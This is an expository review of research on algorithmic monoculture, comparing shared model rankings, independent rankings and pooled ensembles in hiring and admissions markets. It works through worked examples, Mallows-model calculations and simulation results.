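# Whether an ensemble of diverse models can replace independent rankings across many decision-makers

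## Shared rankings, separate rankings and ensembles

Employers, lenders and colleges often use a statistical model to score applicants, and many buy the model from the same few suppliers. This is usually called algorithmic monoculture, which Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, defined as a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. When everyone uses the same model, its mistakes about a person recur wherever that person applies. Giving each decision-maker a separate model would avoid this. A more recent proposal is to combine several different models into one ranking that everyone uses, but researchers disagree about whether this can replace many independent rankings. Most of them write about hiring, so "firm" here means any employer, lender or college that selects from a common pool of applicants.

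Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten firms, and any one model has a 30% chance of scoring the applicant too low, which leads to rejection. If all ten firms use the same model, the applicant has a 30% chance of being rejected by all of them, because the same mistake is repeated at every firm. If each firm has its own model and the models err independently, that probability falls to 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million. The firms are equally accurate in both cases, and the applicant can expect three rejections in each, but the mistakes are correlated only when the firms share a model. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, describe the shared case as one in which several apparent tries at an opportunity resemble a single try.

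In a strict monoculture, all firms use the same ranking of applicants, produced by one model. In a polyculture, each firm uses its own ranking, with independent errors in the ideal case. Real markets probably lie somewhere in between. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widened "monoculture" to include similar systems that share components such as training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) treats monoculture and polyculture as the two ends of a spectrum, with firms that use different language models in the middle.

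An applicant whom every firm rejects suffers systemic exclusion. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) uses the term in this sense and puts the rate at 17.3% for ten language models from different providers. To judge whether such a rate is high, the 2022 paper by Bommasani's group divides the observed rate by the rate expected if the firms' decisions were statistically independent, which is the product of their separate failure rates. A ratio of 1 means that exclusion is no more common than it would be under independence, and a higher ratio means that the same people keep failing. A ratio above 1 does not by itself prove that the models share mistakes, because some of these people may deserve rejection. For example, every law firm will turn away a would-be lawyer who has not passed the bar exam.

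### Scores, errors and cutoffs

Much of the theory rests on a simple model that Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, set out. Each applicant has a true value, which every firm would like to know and no firm can observe. What a firm has is a score:

score = true value + error

Under monoculture, each applicant gets one error, so all firms see the same score. Under polyculture, each applicant gets an independent error at each firm, so ten firms have ten different scores for the same person. A firm makes an offer to anyone whose score exceeds its cutoff, and an applicant with several offers takes the one they like best. Whether an applicant gets any offer therefore depends on their single score under monoculture and, if all firms have the same cutoff, on their highest score under polyculture.

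Peng and Garg assume in their model that all firms want the same people. They think the model best fits firms within one industry. They expect monoculture to do worse where firms' needs differ, because a shared ranking gives less weight to strengths that matter only to a particular firm.

### What an ensemble does

An ensemble is a group of models with a rule for combining their outputs. A shared ensemble is a single ranking that such a group produces and all firms use. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, call this "ensemble monoculture" because every firm still works from the same list.

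Suppose an applicant's true value is 70 and three models give scores of 60, 78 and 75. The mean score is 71, only 1 point too high, because the errors of −10, +8 and +5 largely cancel. Now suppose all three models learned from records that underrate people like this applicant, which lowers each score by 12 points, to 48, 66 and 63. The mean also falls by 12 points, to 59. The models disagree with one another exactly as much as before, and averaging still cancels their individual errors to the same extent, but it does not reduce the 12-point error they share.

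More generally, each model's error can be written as a part that all the models share plus a part of its own. The error of the mean is then the shared part plus the average of the separate parts. If the separate parts are independent and equally variable, the variance of their average is the variance for one model divided by the number of models, so with ten models it is a tenth as large. Adding models does not reduce the shared part.

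An exact identity stands behind the arithmetic. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, restate a result that Krogh and Vedelsby proved in 1994:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the models − average squared distance of the models from their mean

In the first example this gives 1 = 63 − 62, and in the second 121 = 183 − 62. The last term is never negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members. The mean can easily be worse than the best member, though. In the second example one model is off by 4 and the mean is off by 11. Disagreement isn't worth having for its own sake, because a bad model increases both the disagreement and the average error. Wood and colleagues therefore advise against maximising diversity and treat it as one side of a trade-off. They also warn that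 people often cite the 1994 result to explain why all ensembles work, although it covers only squared error and the arithmetic mean.

An aggregation rule turns several scores or rankings into one. The mean, the median and the maximum are all aggregation rules, and the choice among them affects who comes out ahead. An applicant with scores of 65, 65 and 65 narrowly beats one with scores of 90, 50 and 50 on the mean and easily beats them on the median, but loses on the maximum. Taking the maximum imitates polyculture, where a single high score somewhere secures an offer.

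### How models come to differ

If only differing errors cancel, the source of the differences matters a good deal. Two models may be trained on different data. They may use different input features. Hedden and Raghavan imagine several models that all use an applicant's CV, one of which adds a personality test and another the applicant's social media. The models may have different prediction targets, such as whom the firm would have hired in the past or who will perform well in the job. Or they may differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights of a neural network.

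These differences are not equally useful. Changing the seed takes almost no effort, and different random starting points are often enough to make neural networks' errors partly independent. But Cohen and colleagues point out that retraining on the same data can correct errors that come from the seed but not those that come from the training sample. They give the example of a rare group of qualified people who are missing from the data. If the group makes up one in 500 of the population and the sample contains 500 people, the sample has a 37% chance of including none of them. Every model trained on that sample then lacks evidence that these people are qualified, so all the models may reject them, whatever seeds were used.

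Models can also differ in their targets. A model of past hiring and a model of job performance measure different things, so their average measures a mixture of the two. Averaging them is an improvement only if that mixture is closer to what the firms want.

Models can also be trained separately but share inputs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied the vendor pymetrics, which trained a separate model for each position using data from at least 50 of the client's current employees. All the models took their input from online games that applicants played, and twelve of the games were the same for every position. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict.

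### What separate rankings are meant to achieve

Supporters of polyculture claim several different benefits for it, and an ensemble might deliver one without another.

One benefit of separate rankings is better selection overall. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two firms can hire weaker people when they share a ranking than when each uses its own, even if the shared ranking is more accurate. Better selection helps the firms and anyone who gains from having the most able applicants in the jobs.

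Applicants benefit from second chances. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) borrow the legal theorist Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow place through which people must pass to reach many opportunities. A bottleneck is severe when it affects many people and opportunities and when failing to pass it counts heavily against a person or rules them out. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues object to severe bottlenecks even when the test is legitimate, so making the test more accurate would not answer their objection.

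Separate rankings may also help uncover overlooked applicants over time. Hedden and Raghavan describe a hiring platform on which the first few recruiters happen to scroll past a good candidate. The platform treats this as a sign of low quality and stops showing the profile, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Separate systems make different early choices, so together they may try out more people.

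A pooled ranking might well identify the best applicants more accurately than any single model and still leave everyone near the bottom without any offers. By contrast, Jain and colleagues imagine a rich society where people have plenty of second chances under a single algorithm, because it shares out nearly all good things and excludes only 1% of people each year, a different 1% every time. They value variety in models, criteria or decision-makers only so far as it opens opportunities to different people.

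### Fixed capacity and fixed cutoffs

How much polyculture helps rejected applicants depends on whether the number of places can change. Suppose that all applicants are equally good and apply to ten firms, and that each firm accepts the half with the higher scores. Under monoculture, half of the applicants get ten acceptances and the other half get none. Under polyculture with independent errors, only 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, get none. When each firm applies its cutoff without regard to the others, as here, separate rankings almost eliminate systemic exclusion.

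Now suppose that capacity is fixed, meaning the total number of places is set in advance, and that the ten firms together have places for only half of the applicants. They cannot take on 99.9% of the pool, so under polyculture they have to raise their cutoffs until half of the applicants have no offer. Each firm would end up accepting only about the top 7% of its own ranking. Peng and Garg prove in general that the cutoff is higher under polyculture than under monoculture, and that the same number of people go without a place under both. The ranking affects who those people are. It also affects where the successful applicants go, because under monoculture anyone who gets one offer gets them all and can pick their favourite firm.

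Fixed capacity also weakens the claim that rejection by one firm means rejection by all. If firms hire in turn from a single list, the runner-up at one firm is the first choice of the next. Hedden and Raghavan make this point and object that anyone who holds the cutoff constant while switching to polyculture is in effect assuming there are more jobs.

Kim and colleagues simulated both settings with language models that scored real résumés. In one, each firm used a randomly chosen model and interviewed its top quarter of applicants regardless of what the other firms did. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any of 20 firms, compared with 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, if the rankings were independent and random. In the other, 30 firms with one place each hired from 60 applicants, so half of the applicants could not be hired. Those who were hired did best by their own preferences when all firms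 used the same model.

Actual selection often combines the two settings. College places and job openings are roughly fixed in number, and Hedden and Raghavan would say the same of the money available for loans. Earlier screening can look more like a free-standing cutoff. As standard practice, pymetrics marked applicants who scored below 0.5 as "do not recommend", regardless of how many other employers' models had done the same. Film awards, an example from Hedden and Raghavan, have no shared limit, since every jury can honour the same actor.

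The question is whether one ranking built from several models can give firms and applicants what many independent rankings would. One answer, based on Kleinberg and Raghavan's result, is that firms should keep separate rankings because they collectively choose better people that way. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared ensemble can use all the information spread across the separate models, and can therefore match or beat them. A third answer, in the spirit of Jain and colleagues, is that even a very accurate ensemble gives every firm the same list, so every firm rejects the same people.

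## The case for separate rankings: firms together choose better

Kleinberg and Raghavan found that firms can make worse decisions overall when they share a more accurate ranking, even in ordinary times. This differs from the risk that critics of monoculture often describe when they compare it to planting a single crop, which does well until one disease destroys the whole harvest. That comparison implies that a shared ranking improves decisions except in an occasional disaster.

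Their model has two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither firm can observe that worth. A firm can use a private ranking, such as one made by its own recruiters, or a ranking from an outside vendor. The firms' private rankings are independent. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but both firms get the same list if they use it. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the top remaining candidate on its list. Candidates accept any offer. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare outcomes by the total worth of the two hires.

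### Two firms and three candidates

A small example shows what independence contributes when all rankings are equally accurate. Candidates A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. The rankings come from a Mallows model, a standard way to generate imperfect rankings, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed weight, here 0.5. A ranking with one pair in the wrong order is therefore half as likely as the correct ranking, and a ranking with two is a quarter as likely.

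| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability | Worth of the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 8/21 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 4/21 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4/21 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 2/21 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 2/21 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1/21 | 1 |

If both firms use one such ranking, they hire its top two names. Their hires are worth 17/7 in total on average, or about 2.429, compared with 3 if the firms had perfect knowledge and 2 if they hired at random.

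If each firm has its own ranking of the same accuracy, the total rises to 365/147, or about 2.483. The first firm to hire gets a candidate worth 10/7 on average either way. The second gets one worth 1 on average from the shared ranking and 155/147, or about 1.054, from its own.

All of this gain comes from cases in which the first firm has hired B. The second firm should then take A rather than C. A shared ranking with B at the top places A ahead of C two times in three, while an independent ranking does so 16 times in 21, or about 76% of the time. The shared ranking is less reliable here because it has already placed A too low by putting B first, which makes it more likely that C is above A too. If the first firm has hired A or C, an independent ranking is no better than the shared one at ordering the remaining two.

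The best candidate, A, also goes without a job less often under separate rankings, 11.6% of the time compared with 14.3% under the shared ranking. B's chances are the same in both cases, so C's chances of getting a job fall by as much as A's rise.

### Why firms choose the shared ranking anyway

Even if separate rankings are better in total, a firm may prefer the vendor's ranking because it is more accurate and each firm cares about its own hire. Suppose the private rankings still have a weight of 0.5 and the vendor's has a weight of 0.46, so the vendor's contains slightly fewer mistakes. The table gives the average worth of one firm's hire when the firm is equally likely to go first or second.

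| | Other firm uses its private ranking | Other firm uses the vendor's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its private ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the vendor's ranking | 1.277 | 1.236 |

If the other firm uses its private ranking, a firm gets 1.277 with the vendor's ranking and 1.241 with its own. If the other firm uses the vendor's ranking, it gets 1.236 with the vendor's and 1.229 with its own. Both firms therefore buy the vendor's ranking and get 1.236 each, less than the 1.241 each would have got if both had used their private rankings. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down because each driver has good reason to use it. The total is highest, at about 2.51, when exactly one firm uses the vendor's ranking. The more accurate ranking is therefore valuable, and the loss arises only when both firms rely on it.

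Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. They call one of them a preference for the first position. When two independent rankings of equal accuracy have different names at the top, the first name on a ranking must be worth more on average than the second name on the same ranking.

This condition determines whether the firm that hires second would rather have its own ranking than an equally accurate shared one. The shared ranking gives it the second name on the list, while its own gives it the first name unless the other firm has already hired that person. If the two rankings agree about the top name, the firm gets a second name either way, and the two second names are equally good on average. If they disagree, its own ranking gives it a first name instead of a second. In the example above, two independent rankings disagree about the top name four times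 in seven, and the first name is then worth 2/21 more than the second on average. The gain from separate rankings is therefore 4/7 × 2/21 = 8/147.

The other condition is a preference for weaker competition, which means that a firm hiring second from its private ranking does better, on average, when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking. In the example, the second firm's hire is worth 1.054 if the first firm also used a private ranking and 1.029 if it used the vendor's.

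If both conditions hold, then however accurate the private rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that each firm strictly prefers to use, whatever the other firm does. Yet the total would be higher if both firms used their private rankings. The proof also assumes that the probabilities of different rankings change smoothly with accuracy, that rankings approach perfection as accuracy increases, and that a more accurate ranking gives a better top candidate even after some candidates are gone.

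If the other firm uses its private ranking, a firm does better with the vendor's ranking whether it goes first or second, because the vendor's ranking is more accurate and is independent of the other firm's choice.

Now suppose the other firm uses the vendor's ranking. If that ranking is only as accurate as a private one, the preference for the first position makes the private ranking the better choice. If the vendor's ranking is nearly perfect, it is better to share it. Because outcomes change smoothly, there must be a level of accuracy in between at which the firm does equally well either way. At that point:

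total if both share = private ranking going first + private ranking going second behind the vendor's ranking

total if both use private rankings = private ranking going first + private ranking going second behind another private ranking

The first line follows because a firm gets the same from sharing as from switching to its private ranking. The two lines differ only in their last term, and the preference for weaker competition makes that term larger in the second line. So the total is lower when both firms share. If the vendor's ranking becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers to use it, and the total is still lower than with private rankings.

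### How large the loss is

In the three-candidate example, the loss occurs only when the vendor's weight is between about 0.45 and 0.468, and even at the worst point the total falls by less than 1%. Below 0.45, the vendor's ranking is so accurate that sharing it also gives the higher total. Above 0.468, a firm whose rival already uses the vendor's ranking does better with its private one, so the two firms would not both adopt the vendor's.

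Kleinberg and Raghavan's figures are similar. With three firms and four candidates, the average hire was worth about 0.551 under the shared ranking and 0.552 under private ones. In another case, with three candidates and normally distributed errors, sharing a ranking reduced the total value of the hires by about 4%. Candidates in that case were worth zero on average, so the 4% is a share of what the rankings add over random hiring. Measured the same way, the worst loss in the example above is also about 4%.

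Larger losses are possible in theory. If some candidates would cost a firm more than they bring in, Kleinberg and Raghavan can construct cases where the best possible total is positive but the total under sharing is negative. If no candidate has negative worth, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; a different Kleinberg) shows that firms choosing their own rankings always get at least half of the best attainable total, provided the rankings are more often right than wrong about any two candidates.

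The result also depends on the kind of mistakes in the rankings. The two conditions always hold in the Mallows model. However, that model uses only the order of the candidates, not the gaps in quality between them, so two neighbors in the true order are as easy to confuse when one is brilliant and the other hopeless as when they are nearly equal. Kleinberg and Raghavan advise some caution for this reason. They also studied rankings based on scores with random errors. For three candidates, they proved that both conditions hold if the errors follow a normal or a Laplace distribution (a more sharply peaked curve with fatter tails). With 15 candidates and Laplace errors, they found a case in which a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

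In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard way to generate rankings, sharing a ranking makes no difference to how well firms hire. The model draws names one at a time, with better candidates more likely to come up at each draw. After the first firm hires someone, each remaining candidate is as likely to be next on the shared list as to be the top remaining name on a new list. This suggests that independent rankings do not guarantee better hiring, and that whether they help depends on the kinds of errors the rankings contain.

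Firms may also avoid some of the loss on their own. In the model, when the vendor's ranking is only slightly better, either one firm buys it and the other doesn't, or each firm decides at random. Kleinberg and Raghavan also computed what five firms would do if they hired in a known order from six candidates. The first firm always did best with the more accurate ranking, but for the other four, every possible pattern of choices was best at some combination of accuracies.

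Firms can also use a shared ranking without always taking the top name. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) examines whom each firm should interview in a market that already has one algorithm. When all firms interview the applicants with the highest scores, they waste effort on the same people. Welfare can improve greatly if firms account for this congestion when choosing whom to interview.

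### Many firms

The case for separate rankings becomes much stronger with many firms. Peng and Garg studied a market with many applicants and fewer places than applicants. Applicants have preferences among firms, and firms compare applicants by their scores. Peng and Garg assume that the market reaches a stable matching, meaning that no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to what they ended up with.

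A stable matching can be described by a set of cutoff scores, one for each firm, that exactly fill the places. Peng and Garg assume that firms are equally large and that applicants' tastes are random. No firm is then more popular than another, so all have the same cutoff. Under polyculture, an applicant therefore gets a job if their highest score clears that cutoff.

When everyone has many scores, luck raises everyone's highest score by a similar amount, so the highest score can still be a good guide to ability. Suppose Alice has a true value of 0.6 and Bob 0.5, and each score contains an error equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. With one score each, Bob scores higher than Alice 40.5% of the time. If they compare their best of ten scores, this falls to 16.5%, and with 25 scores each it falls to 3.4%. With 100 scores each, his chance is about one in 80,000. By then both have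 almost certainly had an error close to the maximum of 0.5 at some firm, so the difference between their best scores is close to the difference in their true values.

This works even if errors have no fixed maximum. With normal errors, the highest error keeps growing as the number of scores increases, but it also becomes more predictable. Peng and Garg call an error distribution "maximum concentrating" if the highest of many errors almost always lies close to its average. This is roughly true of distributions whose upper tail is lighter than an exponential distribution's. They proved that under polyculture with such errors, the probability of getting a job approaches, as the number of firms grows, 1 for everyone good enough to deserve a place and 0 for everyone else. Under monoculture, the number of firms makes no difference, because every applicant still has only one score.

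The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a market like those Peng and Garg simulated. True values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and there are places for half the applicants. The last two columns are for a fairly strong applicant, with a true value of 0.7.

| Rankings | Cutoff | Average value of hires | Chance of a job at 0.7 | Chance of favourite firm at 0.7 |
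|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared | 0.50 | 0.667 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 separate | 0.67 | 0.696 | 78% | 53% |
| 5 separate | 0.83 | 0.730 | 90% | 37% |
| 25 separate | 0.96 | 0.749 | 99.9% | 24% |

Perfect knowledge would give an average value of 0.75, so 25 firms with quite unreliable scores come within about a thousandth of that without exchanging any information. This is a far bigger gain than the one with two firms and three candidates. Peng and Garg point out that, with enough firms, even very noisy separate rankings beat a much more accurate shared ranking that still makes some mistakes. But the theorem requires the firms' errors to be independent.

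### When large errors are common

The same mechanism can work against polyculture. As the number of firms grows, the cutoff rises, and applicants need a larger error in their favour to clear it. The outcome depends on how much less often weaker applicants get a large enough error than stronger ones do.

Suppose Alice's true value is 70, Bob's is 60 and the cutoff is 100, so Alice needs an error above 30 and Bob needs one above 40. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10, Alice is about 43 times as likely as Bob to clear the cutoff at any one firm. If the cutoff rises to 110, she is about 110 times as likely, so a higher cutoff separates them better.

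Now suppose that very large errors are more common, with the chance of an error above a large number x falling only in proportion to 1/x². Alice is 1.8 times as likely as Bob to clear a cutoff of 100. To clear a cutoff of 1,070, she needs an error above 1,000 and he needs one above 1,010, so she is only 2% more likely to succeed. Success at the higher cutoff therefore depends almost entirely on who happens to get a huge error.

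Peng and Garg (2024) proved this in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*. They call errors long-tailed if an error above some very high level almost certainly exceeds that level by any further fixed amount as well. The Pareto distribution, which economists often use for large incomes, is an example. In their example of college admissions, such errors make every applicant's chance of a place approach the same number as the number of colleges grows, whatever the applicant's true value. If there are places for half of the applicants, everyone's chance approaches 50%, as in a lottery. A single shared ranking with the same errors would do better, since better applicants would still be more likely to score above its cutoff.

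Exponential errors lie on the boundary. If their average size is 10, Alice is about 2.7 times as likely as Bob to clear any cutoff that neither could reach without a positive error, however high. In simulations with 2,000 students and 1,000 places, Peng and Garg found that with exponential errors the number of colleges hardly affected who got in. They leave open exactly what happens between the two extremes.

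The later paper also no longer requires colleges to be equally popular or equally large, so long as none has a disproportionate share of the places. The main difficulty in the proof is that cutoffs can now differ. Peng and Garg look for the lowest narrow band that contains many colleges' cutoffs. If only a few colleges have lower cutoffs, they have too few places to change the overall outcome, and an applicant's highest score among the colleges in the band determines whether they get a place, much as before. If many colleges have lower cutoffs, those cutoffs must be widely spread, so nearly everyone with a realistic chance of clearing the highest of them is almost certain to clear at least one of the lowest.

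Both theorems also hold, in a slightly weaker form, for any large group of colleges within a wider market that want the same students. Firms in one industry therefore need only agree among themselves on what makes a good applicant, even if firms elsewhere want something quite different.

It is hard to say which case best describes real hiring. Scores on a fixed scale cannot contain unlimited errors, which seems to favour polyculture. But if Alice and Bob can both sometimes reach the top score of 100, with enough attempts both probably will, and their highest scores will no longer distinguish them. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that everyone's errors follow the same distribution, so Alice can always score higher than Bob's best.

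### A test with income data

Peng and Garg also tried the comparison with trained models, whose errors need not follow any convenient distribution. They used ACSIncome, a dataset based on a US Census Bureau survey, to predict whether a person's income is above a certain level, and they counted people above it as good applicants. They trained a simple model on each of the 45 possible pairs of the ten available features and kept the 20 most accurate. From these they drew 50 random sets of five models with similar accuracy. In each simulated market, five firms with 1,000 places each chose from 13,593 people in Texas, of whom 5,055 had incomes above the level.

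In 47 of the 50 sets, five firms with five different models selected more good applicants than they would have if all had used the best of those models. With data from California, they did so in only 19 of the 50 sets, though in 44 they beat the average of the five markets in which all firms shared one model. Peng and Garg suggest that the errors in California may not be light-tailed enough for their theorem to apply.

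These results support separate rankings over a single narrow model, but part of the advantage may come from extra information, since each model used two features and five models together could use as many as ten. Hedden and Raghavan argue that firms could also benefit from that information by combining the same rankings into one.

### What applicants gain from a shared ranking

In all 50 of the Texas sets, successful applicants got firms they liked better when every firm used the same model, because under a shared ranking an applicant gets offers from every firm or from none. In the market with 25 firms described above, all successful applicants get their favourite firm under a shared ranking, compared with only 29% under separate rankings.

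Peng and Garg also proved that, if the errors have the same distribution in both systems, no applicant is less likely to get their favourite firm under a shared ranking. The chance of an offer from that firm depends on one score and the firm's cutoff, which is lower when the ranking is shared. Research on school admissions has similarly found that, when schools use lotteries to choose between equally qualified pupils, more pupils get their first choice if each has one number for all schools than if each school draws a new one.

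This creates a dilemma for strong applicants. Under a shared ranking, the applicant with a true value of 0.7 in the earlier table has a 70% chance of getting their favourite firm and a 30% chance of no job. With 25 separate rankings, they are almost certain to get a job but have only a 24% chance of getting their favourite firm. Which is better depends on how much they fear having no job. An applicant with a true value of 0.4 has more reason to prefer the shared ranking, because it gives them a 40% chance of a job and they have practically none with 25 separate rankings.

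These comparisons assume that applicants favour different firms. Peng and Garg also ran simulations in which applicants largely agreed about which firms were best, and in which they preferred nearby firms. Firms still chose better applicants with separate rankings, and successful applicants still got firms they liked more with a shared ranking.

Separate rankings also reward people for sending more applications, because each one is another chance of a high score. Under a shared ranking, another application gets the same score, so it cannot turn a rejection into a job. Peng and Garg see this as a fairness problem, particularly in college admissions, because applications cost money. In the 2021–22 admissions cycle, US students who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App, a shared application form, were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

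Differences in how many applications people send also hurt firms. Suppose that in the market with 25 firms, applicants send anywhere from 1 to 25 applications, with every number equally common and unrelated to ability. With separate rankings, an applicant with a true value of 0.7 has a 31% chance of a job after one application, 84% after five and over 99% after fifteen. Someone with a true value of 0.5 who applies everywhere has a 95% chance, while someone with a true value of 0.9 who applies to one firm has only a 51% chance. The average value of hires falls from 0.749 to 0.731. This is still well above the 0.667 under a shared ranking, but the advantage of separate rankings has shrunk by about a fifth.

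## The case for pooling models into one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that separate rankings can lead to better hiring than one shared ranking. Hedden and Raghavan, writing in April 2026, agree, but the comparison gives the separate rankings more information. Ten firms with separate rankings have ten estimates of each applicant, while ten firms sharing a ranking have only one estimate of each. A shared ensemble built from all ten estimates would have the same information as the separate rankings, and Hedden and Raghavan argue that firms using it can hire at least as well.

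They keep two assumptions from the earlier models: all firms want the same people, and different models err independently. They find independent errors implausible for both human recruiters and algorithms, but assume them because that is the best case for polyculture.

### Ranking by the highest score

Suppose the firms in Peng and Garg's market send their scores to a platform instead of acting on them individually. The platform ranks applicants by the highest score each received from any firm, and every firm hires from that ranking.

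The platform's list gives jobs to the same people as polyculture does. Peng and Garg showed that under polyculture, an applicant gets a job exactly when their highest score exceeds a cutoff shared by all firms. The platform's list applies the same rule with its own cutoff. Both systems fill the same number of places, so the two cutoffs must be equal. Peng and Garg's theorem about many firms therefore applies to this ensemble too, so with light-tailed errors and enough models, the ensemble selects only the best applicants.

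The ensemble changes where people work. Suppose the cutoff is 80, and an applicant scores 84 at one firm and below 80 at the other 24. Under polyculture they get one offer, with a one in 25 chance that it comes from their favourite firm. Under the ensemble their 84 counts at every firm, so they get 25 offers and choose. In the previous section's 25-firm market, 29% of successful applicants got their favourite firm under separate rankings. With this ensemble all of them would, and the firms would hire people who were just as good. If the platform runs every model on every applicant, applicants also can't collect more scores by sending more applications.

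The match is exact only because all firms have the same cutoff. Suppose a popular firm has a cutoff of 90 and another has a cutoff of 80. An applicant who scores 84 at the second firm gets a job there, but one who scores 88 at the first does not. The platform would then have to rank applicants by the largest margin by which any of their scores exceeds that firm's cutoff. It could find the cutoffs by simulating the separate market. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a central system can always copy polyculture's results in this way.

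### Using all the scores

Copying polyculture is rarely the best use of the scores, because an applicant's highest score decides whether they get a job and the other 24 make no difference. Peng and Garg themselves compare this to judging students by their best test result, when it would be natural to take the average.

If each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points, luck gives the highest of 25 scores a standard deviation of about 5.1 points, compared with 2 for their mean. The average of four scores is about as reliable as the highest of 25.

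The right ensemble cannot do worse on average than polyculture. It ranks applicants by their expected true value given all the scores, which gives the highest expected total for any number of places. Polyculture selects people using the same scores, so its expected total can at most equal that. If the errors are normal and equally variable, ranking by the mean score gives this ideal list, because the mean contains all the information the scores give about an applicant. With other kinds of error, the designer has to know which rule gives the ideal list.

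In the example with candidates worth 2, 1 and 0, polyculture already reaches this limit. Suppose a platform uses both firms' private rankings to calculate each candidate's expected worth, and has the firms hire the top two. The expected total is 365/147, or about 2.483, the same as with separate rankings.

Suppose one ranking is X, Y, Z and the other is Z, X, Y. Separately, the firms hire X and Z. Given both rankings, the expected worth is 1.4 for X, 1.0 for Z and 0.6 for Y, so the platform would hire the same two people. Only one of the three candidates goes unhired, and for every possible pair of rankings, separate hiring leaves out a candidate with the lowest, or joint lowest, expected worth, so the platform cannot improve on it.

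A fourth candidate changes this. Let the candidates be worth 3, 2, 1 and 0, and suppose that one firm ranks them W, X, Y, Z and the other ranks them Z, X, Y, W. Separately, each firm hires the candidate at the top of its own list, so they hire W and Z, and neither hires X. But the rankings disagree about W and Z, and agree only that X is better than Y. Given both rankings, X has an expected worth of 2, W and Z have 1.5 each, and Y has 1. The platform would therefore hire X and either W or Z, for an expected total of 3.5 instead of 3.

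The table gives the average total over all possible rankings, with the same Mallows weight of 0.5 as before.

| | Three candidates | Four candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One shared ranking | 2.429 | 4.029 |
| Two separate rankings | 2.483 | 4.120 |
| The same two rankings pooled | 2.483 | 4.177 |
| Perfect knowledge | 3 | 5 |

With four candidates, pooling increases the gain from separate rankings by more than half. Larger markets usually contain many more people like X, whom several firms rate well but none ranks first.

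### Hedden and Raghavan's simulations

Hedden and Raghavan tested the argument on larger simulated markets, each with 1,000 candidates. They compared an ordinary monoculture, a polyculture with independent estimates, and an ensemble monoculture in which all firms used the mean of the polyculture's estimates. Candidates' true values came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and estimates had normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5.

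Hedden and Raghavan ran two versions, one close to each of the earlier models. In the sequential version, firms hired one candidate each in random order, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. In the simultaneous version, each firm had ten jobs, candidates had random preferences among firms, and a standard procedure produced a stable matching. They varied the number of firms, averaged over 1,000 runs, and scaled the average value of the hires from 0 (the worst possible hires) to 1 (the best).

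The order was the same in every case. The ensemble did best, the polyculture followed closely, and the ordinary monoculture was somewhat further behind.

In a rough calculation for ten firms with ten jobs each, the ordinary monoculture achieves about 89% of the gain that perfect knowledge would bring over random hiring, the polyculture about 96%, and the ensemble about 99%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having ten estimates instead of one, and pooling the estimates rather than using them separately adds less.

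The design suits the ensemble because the errors are normal and equally variable, which is exactly when the mean is the best rule, and because the ensemble has one independent model per firm. With only one or two models, most of the gain would disappear.

### Which aggregation rule suits which errors

The mean can do worse than polyculture if the errors are distributed differently. The table shows how much luck affects the combined score when 25 models judge the same applicant, measured as the standard deviation of the combined error, so lower is better. The highest score tends to be too high, but this raises everyone's score alike, so it does not affect the order.

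| Errors in the 25 scores | Mean | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Evenly spread between fixed limits, standard deviation 10 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Normal, but one score in ten has a standard deviation of 100 | 6.6 | 2.8 | 64 |

Evenly spread errors favour ranking applicants by their highest score because, as with Alice and Bob, almost everyone's largest error comes close to the same limit. The market in the previous section's table had errors of this kind. With 25 firms, the average value of the hires was 0.749 under separate rankings and would be slightly lower, at 0.747, if the firms pooled their scores by the mean. With five firms, the mean does better, at 0.733 compared with 0.730 for separate rankings. In both cases, using the midpoint between an applicant's highest and lowest scores does better than separate rankings or the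 mean.

The median is the right rule when scores occasionally contain wild errors, because one huge mistake can shift a mean a long way but moves the median only slightly. The highest score is almost useless with such errors, since there is a 72% chance that at least one of an applicant's 25 scores contains a wild error in their favour. Peng and Garg's result that polyculture turns into a lottery when errors are long-tailed is an extreme case of the same problem. The ensemble perhaps has its clearest advantage here, because its designer can change the rule, while a market of separate firms always goes by the highest score, whatever the errors are like.

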